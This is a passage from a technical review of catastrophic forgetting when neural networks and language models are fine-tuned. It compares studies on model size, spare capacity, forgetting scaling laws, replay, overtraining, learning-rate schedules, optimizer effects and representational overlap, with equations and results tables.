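Several weaker patterns ran in the same direction. Small and medium models lost the most in mathematics. They also accounted for most of the decline in how fully models covered a question and how reliably they produced a required format. They were the main ones to start refusing requests that lacked some information, which lowered Gemma's score on such requests by 54.9%. The researchers found no clear dependence on size for coding, reasoning, multilingual ability, instruction following or refusal of unsafe requests, and they name no ability for which larger models consistently lost more.

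These patterns could still come from differences between model families. The Gemma models often changed a great deal, and both are in the small and medium groups. The only large model that began refusing incomplete requests was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the apparent benefit of size there depends on a single model. That model was also released later than the small Llama. Unlike the others, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its total size may overstate how large it is in practice.

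The type of training made a clearer difference than size. When Thede and colleagues matched the data and training settings, preference training lowered scores by about 2.5% on average and instruction training by up to 12.7%. They used the same training settings for all seven models, but their learning rates were low, at most a tenth of the lowest rate in the *RL's Razor* experiments.

### Right answers that turned wrong

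Harmon and colleagues found that larger models mostly forgot less. They compared almost 30 released models with the models that developers had started from, rather than fine-tuning any themselves, and used 12 benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subjects. To measure forgetting, they counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses.

The table shows four sets of models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The first number in each cell is forgetting in percentage points. The number in brackets is forgetting divided by the most that the model could have lost after correction for guessing.

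| Change in the model | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model trained on instructions | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Coding model trained on instructions | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| General model pretrained further on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Instruction model trained on a few reasoning examples | not tested | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

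In three of the four rows, larger models forgot less on both measures. In the fourth, further pretraining on code, the loss in points rose and then fell with size, but larger models lost a smaller share of their existing ability.

Some results differ from the averages. When the general models trained on instructions, forgetting on logic fell from 10.9 points at 3 billion parameters to 4.6 at 32 billion. In a small group of tests that mixed general facts, counting and simple stories, forgetting rose from 6.8 points to 23.4 at 14 billion, then fell to 15.3 at 32 billion. Whether size protects knowledge therefore depends on the kind of knowledge tested.

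The last row also shows that the result depends on how forgetting is measured. After training on the reasoning examples, the models missed some questions they had previously answered correctly, but they corrected a larger number of earlier mistakes. Average scores therefore rose at all three sizes and, taken alone, would show no forgetting.

Counting individual answers can overstate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues generated answers with some randomness, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on another without having changed. Their correction removes lucky guesses on questions the model cannot answer, but not lapses on questions it usually can. If larger models answer more consistently, they will seem to forget less. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that seems to have changed little in training, still showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 points of improvement,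 which gives an idea of the size of this random variation. A 3-billion-parameter model might vary more, which would account for part of the difference between sizes.

The released models also differ in ways that outside researchers did not control. Developers may have used different settings for different sizes and rejected versions that forgot too much. Some losses came from answer formats, because models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software could miss them. These results describe what happened to models that developers chose to release, but they do not isolate the effect of size.

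### Comparing the studies

The table sets these studies beside the image experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues.

| Study | Models and sizes | What the models could lose | Yardstick | Settings varied for each size? | Did larger models forget less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Image transformers, 5.7M to 86.7M; ResNets, 14M to 62.6M | An earlier image task | Accuracy drop and forgetting frontier | Yes | Yes |
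| Luo and colleagues | BLOOMZ, 1.1B to 7.1B; mT0, 1.2B and 3.7B | Knowledge, reasoning and reading | Relative drop, averaged over five stages | No | No; they forgot more, but for BLOOMZ the trend disappears after correction for guessing |
| *RL's Razor* | Qwen 2.5, 3B to 14B | Six general tests | Shape of the forgetting frontier | Yes | No; about the same |
| *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 14B | The same six tests | Absolute and relative drop | No; chosen on the 3B model | No; they forgot more |
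| Thede and colleagues | Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 4B to 80B | Abilities, default behavior and carrying out instructions | Relative change | No | Not consistently; they did for citation |
| Harmon and colleagues | Mainly Qwen 2.5 and models built from it, 3B to 32B | Twelve benchmarks | Right answers turned wrong, corrected for guessing | Unknown; developers chose them | Mostly yes |

How forgetting is measured explains the BLOOMZ result well. Those models started with very different amounts to lose, and they ended near chance on MMLU. After correction for guessing, their scores are no good evidence that larger models forget more. The choice of measure also explains why forgetting after further pretraining on code seems unrelated to size when measured in points, but smaller in larger models when measured as a share of what they knew.

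The choice of standard does not explain why the image experiments disagree with *RL's Razor*. The largest image transformer had a higher frontier and also lost far fewer points, so the larger models forgot less by either standard. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including the kind of model, the range of sizes and the type of loss. The language-model studies mostly measured general abilities from earlier training, and the image models also lost such abilities more readily than they lost a fine-tuned task.

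The disagreement between the two Qwen 2.5 experiments is the hardest to explain. Both used the same six tests, but one found no difference between sizes and the other found more forgetting in larger models. Correcting for guessing does not remove the disagreement. One plausible explanation is the training settings, because *RL's Razor* tried many at each size, while the other study applied settings chosen for a 3-billion-parameter model to one almost five times as large. But the new tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show that the settings caused the disagreement. Repeating the five writing tasks with a separate search for settings at each size would test this.

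Thede and colleagues also used fixed settings, but found that larger models did not generally forget more. Their low learning rates may be part of the reason, since training has to change a model fairly heavily before it can damage one size much more than another.

None of the five language-model studies separated the number of parameters from the amount of pretraining text per parameter. If all the Qwen 2.5 models saw similar amounts of text, the smallest saw the most text per parameter and had the least spare capacity for new information. That might help explain why the smaller released models forgot more, but it makes the opposite result with LoRA harder to explain.

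## Spare capacity and the scaling law for forgetting

A model stores old and new information in the same fixed number of parameters, so it may run out of room. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. At that rate, a 6-million-parameter model holds 1.5 to 3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a few long novels, and a 7-billion-parameter model holds over a thousand times as much. Models do not keep most of their training text word for word, because general patterns cover much of it. They need storage mainly for details they cannot infer, such as names and dates, and more text brings more of these details.

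In symbols, the capacity account is

information lost ≥ I_old + I_new − cN

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Here N is the number of parameters, c is the number of bits each can store, I_old is the information the model already holds and I_new is what fine-tuning adds. The room left before fine-tuning, cN − I_old, is the model's spare capacity. Larger models should forget less because the same new text takes up a smaller share of it. But the inequality gives only a minimum, and a model with plenty of room can still forget more.

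### A formula for the rise in loss

Bethune and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how forgetting changes with model size and the amount of new text:

L_pt(after) = L_pt(before) + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

L_pt is the loss on pretraining text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the fraction of the training mix that comes from replay. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated separately for each kind of new text.

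They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, computer code, books and parliamentary debates. They used five amounts of new text and five replay fractions from 0 to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. They let every parameter change and measured each model when its loss on held-out text of the new kind was lowest. A model with more new text takes longer to reach that point and moves further from its pretrained state, which is why forgetting increases with D in the formula.

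For scientific papers from arXiv, the constants are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. N and D must be raw counts (in millions, the middle term would come to an absurd 270 nats). For the smallest model, 30 million new tokens and no replay, the middle term is

1523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 1523 × 175 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62 nats

The table shows the same calculation for the other sizes. The published constants are rounded, so the middle terms could be off by up to about 20%.

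| Parameters | Middle term, no replay | Middle term, 1% replay | Total rise, no replay | Total rise, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 109M | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 334M | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 665M | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1.27B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Without replay, increasing model size 31-fold cuts the middle term about 13-fold. In the formula, replay has the same effect as increasing model size. With 1% replay, 1 + B·p is 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44, so a 41-million-parameter model has the same middle term as a model with about 264 million parameters and no replay. In one run, 1% replay took only about 600,000 tokens of old text. Replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text.

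The constant E does not shrink with size, and for the largest model it makes up over half of the predicted rise. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended with a very low rate, which helps a model converge, and fine-tuning undid some of that benefit by raising the rate again. Even a model fine-tuned only on pretraining text would get slightly worse, so this part of the forgetting does not come from a lack of spare capacity.

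The other kinds of text show the same pattern, but its strength varies. Doubling the model's size cuts the middle term by 20% for web pages and 43% for books. When the smallest model is fine-tuned on 30 million new tokens, the term ranges from 0.12 nats for web pages, which resemble the pretraining text, to 1.8 nats for mathematics problems, which do not. Using 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 3.6 times larger for court opinions and 92 times larger for mathematics, with the other kinds of text in between. In all 12 cases α is larger than β, so the formula predicts less forgetting in larger models even if the amount of new text grows in proportion to their size.

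### How well the formula isolates size

The formula predicts the loss after fine-tuning with an average error of 0.49%. This percentage makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because most of that loss was present before fine-tuning and is given to the formula as an input. For a loss of 3 nats, the error is about 0.015 nats, which is small compared with the smallest model's rise of 0.68 nats but larger than the formula's middle term for the largest model with replay.

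All five models were pretrained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so each used about the same fraction of its capacity. A larger model therefore had more spare capacity in total, which fits the capacity account. Because this ratio barely varied, the formula cannot predict what happens to a small model trained on far more text.

Bethune and colleagues also fine-tuned the two largest models at about a third of the others' learning rate, which by itself tends to reduce forgetting. They set each model's rate to one-thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was lower for the two largest. In one test, they fitted the formula to only the three smaller models, which shared a rate, and predicted the loss of the two larger ones with an average error of 0.83%. This suggests that the lower rate was not the main reason the larger models forgot less, but it is weak evidence because most of the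 runs used some replay and many had little forgetting to predict.

Even a small rise in loss can undo a large amount of pretraining. The researchers estimate that forgetting wiped out up to 80% of the smaller models' pretraining progress. The larger models lost a smaller share, but that share represented more hours of computing because their pretraining had used so much more.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) gives an earlier law, which relates forgetting to the number of parameters that fine-tuning changes. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned a single model, Llama 2 7B chat, with LoRA adapters of different sizes. Forgetting rose with both the number of trained parameters and the number of training steps. Most of the variation in forgetting tracked how well the model learned the new data. On general instructions, each 0.1-nat drop in loss on the new data came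 with about 0.17 nats of forgetting. This is compatible with Bethune and colleagues' result, because a larger model can forget less even if changing more of its parameters increases forgetting.

Kalajdzievski also tested the model on 50 harmful requests. It refused 32 before fine-tuning, 24 after training on 100 news articles and 16 after training on general instructions. Neither dataset was designed to change how often it refused.

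### Filling a small model

To test capacity more directly, Marek and colleagues trained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000 to fill its capacity. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing changes in their outputs on old text. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and the strength of the penalty determined how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

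A related experiment suggests that the second model had no spare capacity left. When the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish together until it stopped improving, it could not reach a low loss on both. The two languages were interleaved, so the order of training did not cause this.

They then compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss. They fine-tuned each one until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. The larger models forgot less. With a strong penalty, the smaller models sometimes never reached the Spanish target. This comparison avoids two of the problems in earlier studies because the models started equally good at the old text and learned the new text equally well.

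The experiments do not, however, separate a model's size from how much of its capacity is already used. A larger model reaches a given loss after less training, so the larger models had also seen less text per parameter. When size was fixed at 6 million parameters and only the amount of text varied, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. The experiments therefore support spare capacity as an explanation, but they do not show that a large model and a small one would forget different amounts if they were equally full.

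### Replay matters more than size

Marek and colleagues also measured the effect of replay across many combinations of model size and pretraining length, using general web text as the old data and mathematics as the new. Replay removed most of the forgetting and mattered more than size. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones still forgot slightly less.

Their form of replay adds a second term to the training loss:

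L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the loss on new text, λ sets how strongly training protects the old behavior, and L_replay is either the next-token loss or the KL divergence, measured on old text. The KL version works somewhat better because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the one that appeared.

Developers often do not have a model's pretraining data, but the model can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruction model only the marker for the start of a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The researchers replayed such passages while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL version, the model's scores on three general knowledge and science tests hardly fell.

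Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL version of replay. With the next-token version, it caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model also had to learn the unfamiliar text. Replay protects old behavior when it keeps the model's predictions from changing, which ordinary training on vaguely similar text may not do.

If a model trained with replay can keep its old predictions and still learn the new text as well as it would without replay, it had room for both, so its forgetting without replay had some cause other than a lack of capacity. In these experiments, only models that were very small or had trained for very long failed to do both.

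### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which they call catastrophic overtraining. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each version. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on following instructions and about 2% lower on several general tests, roughly level with a version trained on only 1.5 trillion.

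A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model did not show the effect when trained the same way on up to 3 trillion tokens. At 3 trillion tokens, it had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model showed the effect above roughly 2,500. If this ratio determines when the effect appears, it would appear in the larger model at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

A nearly full model should behave this way, but another of their experiments suggests a cause besides overwriting. They pretrained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. For the same amount of noise, models with more pretraining lost more performance. Noise contains no information to store, so the loss could not come from new information replacing old. Longer training had made the models more sensitive to any change in their parameters. This might be because a full model relies heavily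 on every parameter, but the experiment does not show that.

The noise experiment also explains why the harm appears only late in pretraining. A model's final loss depends on its loss before the parameters change and how much the change increases that loss. Early on, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more training still helps. Later, the damage from the change grows faster than the model improves, so more training raises the final loss. This happens earlier when the change to the parameters is larger.

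Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the way developers lower the learning rate during pretraining. In a valley of the loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last and the model leaves the valley. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharp valleys, and halving the rate allows valleys twice as sharp. Sharper valleys make forgetting worse, as in Mehta and colleagues' account of flat minima. Language models are trained with noisier and more complicated methods than plain gradient descent, so the exact threshold may not apply to them.

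The strongest support comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues estimated the model's sharpness from how much random noise changed its predictions. The estimate stayed flat while the rate was steady. When the rate fell, both the estimate and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped. If the model had been running out of spare capacity, forgetting should also have risen during the long steady phase. The researchers note that this evidence is a correlation, and developers often also change the training text in the final phase.

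In a more controlled test, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*) pretrained 60-million-parameter models on the same 192 billion tokens and changed only how long the learning rate took to fall at the end. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting. The schedule therefore affects forgetting even when model size and the amount of text stay the same.

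Learning rate decay is probably not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones with more pretraining were still more fragile. Either the amount of text itself matters, or a model keeps getting sharper the longer it spends at low learning rates.

Watts and colleagues also used a training method that avoids sharp valleys directly. At each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favors regions where the loss stays low nearby, but takes about twice the usual computation. When 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on code to the same new loss, the old loss rose by 0.5 nats for a standard model and by 0.1 for one trained this way. Models trained this way also forgot less than standard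 models with the same pretraining loss, so their advantage did not come from having learned less in pretraining.

The two models had the same number of parameters and the same 3,200 tokens per parameter, and they learned the new text equally well, so a lack of capacity cannot have forced the standard model to lose the extra 0.4 nats. The model that Marek and colleagues filled had over five times as much text per parameter, and capacity does seem to run out at that extreme. At lower ratios, most forgetting seems to depend on how training arranged the parameters.

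The method also works on a model pretrained in the usual way. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more. Using the flatter method for those 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31% compared with the standard method.

These results seem to conflict with the image experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues, in which longer pretraining reduced forgetting and never made it worse. Their models may not have trained long enough to reach the turning point. Ramasesh and colleagues also measured forgetting of a task learned in fine-tuning, while the overtraining studies mostly measured forgetting of general abilities from pretraining. Longer pretraining could reduce the first kind of forgetting but increase the second.

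### The Pythia models and unused words

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, report one of the largest differences in forgetting between language models of different sizes. They trained Pythia models, which share a design and pretraining text, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion.

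Those endpoints exaggerate the effect of size. The 3.1 comes from a run at a high learning rate in which the small model collapsed. The 12-billion-parameter model also collapsed at that rate, with a rise of 6.0 nats. The table uses a lower rate for the smallest model. At that lower rate, the smallest model still forgot about 14 times as much as the largest.

| Pythia model | Learning rate | New tokens per parameter | Forgetting (nats) | Forgetting with a modified optimizer |
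|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.00003 | 0.25 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| 410M | 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 1.4B | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 6.9B | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 12B | 0.00003 | 0.0034 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Every model was trained on the same amount of Korean text, so the largest received about one-seventieth as much new text per parameter as the smallest. Han and colleagues argue that large models forget little because they receive so little new training for their size. The models also differed in how much of their capacity was already in use. Each had seen about 300 billion tokens in pretraining, or about 1,900 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest.

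To see whether forgetting would return with more training, the researchers trained the two largest models on up to 160 million tokens. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in the 12-billion-parameter model, which had a lower learning rate. It had nearly leveled off in both models by 120 million tokens, possibly because the learning rate was falling by then. Even after training on four times as much Korean, the largest model forgot far less than the smallest.

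Han and colleagues also found a cause that has little to do with room. A language model's last layer has a list of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its output embedding w with h, the numbers that represent the context so far. For a token that is not the correct next one, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = p · h

where p is the probability the model gave that token. Training therefore makes the token less likely in that context. An English word that never appears in the Korean text gets this push at every step and never gets one the other way.

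Each gradient is tiny, but Adam, the standard training method for language models, turns it into a large update. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. If tiny gradients always point the same way, this ratio is close to 1 in magnitude, so the parameter moves by almost the full learning rate at each step. A small constant in the denominator, ε, is supposed to prevent this for very small gradients, but its usual value of 0.00000001 is too small to have much effect here.

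The last column of the table shows the results of raising ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. Across four model families, this change removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in the seven settings that trained stably, generally without reducing what the models learned. In a separate experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model lost an average of 3.2 points across five general tests after mathematics training, but only 0.5 with a smaller increase in ε. Much of the forgetting in these runs was therefore a side effect of the optimizer.

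The side effect does not explain why larger models forget less. With the modified optimizer, the smallest Pythia model still forgot about 11 times as much as the largest. The side effect also matters less when the new text uses familiar words. Freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of forgetting in two Pythia models fine-tuned on English instructions.

### Models with hundreds of billions of parameters

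Bethune and colleagues' largest model had 1.27 billion parameters, and the largest in the Korean experiments had 12 billion. Marek and colleagues mostly used models with 46 million or fewer. Applying any of these results to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is a large extrapolation.

For a model with 400 billion parameters fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the formula's middle term is about 0.0007 nats. Almost all of the predicted rise would be the constant E, which comes from the learning rate. Such a model is over 300 times as large as any used to fit the formula, so the exact number means little.

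The capacity argument gives a similar answer without the formula. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model could hold 100 to 200 gigabytes. Thirty million tokens of plain text take up about 0.12 gigabytes, so the model could store every word in about a tenth of a percent of its capacity. Pretraining is also less likely to have filled a model of this size. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. For a 400-billion-parameter model, the same text is fewer than 40 tokens per parameter, not far above the 20 that left plenty of room in the smallest models.

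Lack of room is therefore unlikely to cause forgetting when developers fine-tune a very large model on a modest dataset. The other causes may remain, because developers lower the learning rate when they pretrain large models too, and an optimizer can disturb unused words at any size. If size helps mainly by providing room, its benefit should fade once models have enough. The two largest Pythia models did forget almost the same amount, and Thede and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from size for most abilities. But spare capacity does not explain why larger Qwen 2.5 models forgot more when researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, since a fading benefit would not increase forgetting.

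## Overlap between task representations, and how far training moves them

A model with plenty of spare capacity can still forget, because changing a shared weight to improve the output for one input also changes the outputs for other inputs. The size of this interference depends on how similarly the model processes the inputs and on how far training moves the weights.

### Interference between two inputs

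Suppose a model produces a single number, f(x), for each input x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast that number rises as each parameter increases. If one step of gradient descent trains the model toward the answer y on a new input, its output on an old input changes by about

change in f(old) ≈ η · [y − f(new)] · K(old, new)

K(old, new) = ∇f(old) · ∇f(new)

Here η is the learning rate and y − f(new) is the model's error on the new input. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the two outputs depend on the parameters. When the inputs come from different tasks, researchers call K the cross-task kernel.

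In a model with two parameters, let ∇f(old) be (1, 0) and ∇f(new) be (0.6, 0.8). K is 0.6, and a step that raises the new output by 1 raises the old output by 0.6. If ∇f(new) were (0, 1), K would be zero and the old output would not change.

Interference depends on both similarity and the model's error on the new data. If the model already predicts the new data well, training on it changes the weights only slightly. This may be why web pages, which resemble pretraining text, caused so little forgetting in Bethune and colleagues' experiments.

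Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, extend the calculation from one step to a whole training run:

Δf_old = −K_old,new · (K_new,new)⁻¹ · r_new

Δf_old is the change in the model's outputs on the old data, and r_new is its error on the new data before training, defined here as prediction minus target. K_old,new is a table of kernel values for every pair of old and new inputs. K_new,new is the same kind of table for pairs of new inputs, and its inverse corrects for new examples that push the model in similar directions. Every term used to compute Δf_old is available before the new training begins, so the formula predicts which old outputs will change.

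The formula assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training. This holds exactly if training changes only a final linear layer, and at best approximately if it changes the whole network. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, the predicted and actual changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Between one and six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the change.

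Hidekel and Raviv then penalized output changes in the most vulnerable directions while a network learned five pairs of digits in turn. The penalty cut average forgetting from 99.6 points to 11.3, although outputs changed as much as before in the other directions. A common method that protects individual weights left forgetting at 99.5 points. This is fairly direct evidence that a few kinds of output change cause most of the forgetting, at least in a very small network. However, the penalty needs stored examples from the old tasks, and a simpler penalty on all output changes gave slightly better final accuracy (80.3% against 77.9%).

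### Trace overlap

Ramasesh and colleagues used a simpler measure of similarity. They compared activations, the numbers a layer passes on when the network processes an input, for images from different classes. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activation vectors for one set of images and b₁, b₂ and so on are those for another, the trace overlap is

S = Σ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / √[ Σ (aᵢ · aₖ)² × Σ (bⱼ · bₗ)² ]

where each sum covers all pairs. The top measures similarity between the two sets, and the bottom scales it by the similarity within each set.

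When each side has one vector, S is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), S is 0.6² = 0.36. S is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths.

After training on the first half of CIFAR-10, the average overlap in the last hidden layer between pairs of classes from different halves was 0.907 for a ResNet101 trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pretrained one. For single vectors, those values would correspond to angles of about 18 and 47 degrees.

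Pretraining lowered the overlap at every ResNet size. The overlap also fell as size increased in pretrained ResNets and transformers, but it did not clearly decline with size in ResNets trained from scratch. This matches the forgetting results, where larger models forgot less only if they were pretrained. Transformers also had less overlap than ResNets and generally forgot less.

Less overlap does not always mean less forgetting. In 2021, Ramasesh, Ethan Dyer and Maithra Raghu found that forgetting peaks when two tasks have intermediate similarity, and they derived the same pattern in a simplified model. A linear model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose training from zero weights has taught the model to output 1 on the old input, and it must now output 1 on the new one. Both inputs have length 1, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The model already outputs c on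 the new input, so that output has to rise by 1 − c. This moves the old output away from its correct value by

c(1 − c)

The error is zero when the inputs are unrelated (c = 0) or identical (c = 1), and peaks at 0.25 when c = 0.5. If the correct answer for the new input is −1 instead, the error is c(1 + c), which grows as the inputs become more similar. Training on a very similar task can therefore do the least damage or the most, depending on whether the two tasks have the same answers.

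The drop in overlap from 0.907 to 0.466 between the two ResNets could reduce or increase forgetting, depending on where the peak lies. Lower overlap probably reduces forgetting in this case, because the images belong to different classes and require different answers.

Overlap and forgetting have only been shown to correlate. Larger pretrained models also start more accurate, have more spare capacity and may sit in flatter minima. Ramasesh and colleagues did not vary overlap while holding those properties fixed, and they describe overlap only as a possible partial explanation. Their measurements cover only ten classes of small images. Trace overlap also does not subtract the average activation, so a large component common to every image would make all the classes look similar.

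Activation overlap also captures only part of the cross-task kernel. Graldi and colleagues write the kernel as a sum over layers:

K = Σ_ℓ (similarity of the activations entering layer ℓ) × (similarity of the gradients at layer ℓ)

Two inputs can have very similar activations but interfere little if their gradients at that layer are perpendicular. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the two tasks had separate output layers, and the last hidden layer fed only into those output layers. The activations that Ramasesh and colleagues measured therefore do not appear directly in the cross-task kernel, and are useful only as a proxy for overlap in the earlier, shared layers.

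### Wider networks and longer training

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained networks of different widths from scratch. A two-layer network learned to read handwritten digits at five rotations, from upright to 90 degrees. As its width rose from 32 units to 2,048, average forgetting fell from 36.9 points to 26.7. On 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each, making a ten-layer image network eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 points to 29.4. The wider networks also learned each new task better, so they did not forget less merely because they had learned less in the first place.

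Extra layers did not have the same benefit. The table compares networks with similar numbers of parameters on the CIFAR-100 tasks.

| Layers | Width factor | Parameters | Average forgetting (points) | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.69M | 33.8 | 53.8% |
| 28 | 2 | 1.61M | 37.1 | 46.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 3.72M | 29.4 | 59.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.24M | 37.0 | 50.1% |
| 28 | 3 | 3.58M | 36.2 | 49.4% |

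The 28-layer network with 3.58 million parameters forgot more than the ten-layer one with half as many. Parameter count therefore predicts forgetting poorly in these networks unless their shape is also known. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that depth increases forgetting because gradients grow as they pass back through the layers. By the fifth task in the digit experiments, the first-layer gradient was almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one.

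They offer three explanations for the benefit of width. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks were closer to perpendicular, more of each gradient's entries were near zero, and the weights moved a shorter distance relative to their size. A simple bound shows why distance matters:

rise in old loss ≤ D · G

D is the distance the parameters move while learning the new task. G is the steepest slope of the loss on the old task anywhere within that distance.

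Mirzadeh and colleagues also give an example in which capacity cannot explain a difference in forgetting. A linear model and a two-layer network without nonlinear units can represent the same functions. For one pair of tasks, gradient descent causes no forgetting in the linear model but can cause some in the two-layer network.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, repeated the width comparison with longer training. They again found that wider two-layer networks forgot less on rotated digits, and that the weights of the widest ones hardly moved. Wider ten-layer image networks also forgot less when trained on each task for only a few passes through the data, but not when trained until they had learned each task well. The weights of the ten-layer networks still moved a long way, even at widths greater than people normally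 use.

Wenger and colleagues attribute most of the earlier benefit to incomplete learning, because a network that has not learned a task well has little to forget. That may be true of their own briefly trained networks, but it does not fit the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues, whose wider networks learned more and forgot less. Longer training must also have mattered in some other way.

### Lazy and rich training

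Wide networks can learn without changing any weight much because many small weight changes add up. Suppose a network adds the contributions of N hidden units and divides the total by √N. If training shifts each unit's output weight by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by about √N · δ. To change the output by 1, a network with 100 units needs shifts of about 0.1, and one with 10,000 units needs shifts of about 0.01.

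In lazy training, which occurs in a very wide network of this kind, the weights stay close to their initial values and the hidden features hardly change. The kernel stays nearly constant, and the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial features. In rich training, the network forms new features suited to the task, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

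Graldi and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the conflicting results on width. To test this, they used two parameterizations, which are rules for scaling a network's outputs and learning rate as its width N increases. The second has a number, γ₀, that sets how rich training is.

| | Neural tangent parameterization | Maximal update parameterization |
|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to the sum of the last hidden units | 1/√N | 1/(γ₀N) |
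| Shift per weight needed to change the output by 1 | about 1/√N | about γ₀ |
| Training as width grows | Becomes lazier | Stays equally rich |
| Forgetting as width grows | Falls | Stays about the same when γ₀ = 1 |

The third column shows why γ₀ controls richness. With an output factor of 1/(γ₀N), N shifts of size δ change the output by δ/γ₀, so changing the output by about 1 requires shifts of about γ₀ at any width. Training becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches zero and is fully rich at γ₀ = 1. The researchers made the two versions equivalent at a width of 64. By the same rough calculation, at a width of 4,096 each weight in the first version would need to move only one-eighth as far as in the second.

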